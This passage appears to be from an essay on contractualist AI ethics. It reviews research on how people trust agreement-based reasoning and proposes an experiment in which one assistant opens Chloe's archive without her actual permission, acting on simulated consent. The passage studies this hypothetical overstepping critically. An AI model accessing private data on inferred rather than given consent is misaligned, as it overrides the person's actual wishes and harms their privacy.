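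Agreement-based reasoning may be an exception. Myers and Everett describe an experiment from the 2016 research in which people put more trust in someone who respected others' wishes, even when this meant breaking a moral rule, than in someone who followed rules despite harmful results. In *Does Contractualism Shape Trust and Perceived Agency in Social Robots?*, Gil-Buitrago, Marcos-Vidal and Pretus found that people considered robots and humans who used agreement-based reasoning more reliable and morally trustworthy than utilitarian ones, and more reliable than those who followed rules.

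These findings are encouraging for contractualist AI, but it is easier to trust an assistant that respects a wish someone has expressed than one that acts on a wish it has inferred. Researchers could test the difference by describing to participants one assistant that opens Chloe's archive after she gives permission and another that opens it after simulating her consent. They could then say that Chloe objected when she got back, and measure how much trust each assistant lost.
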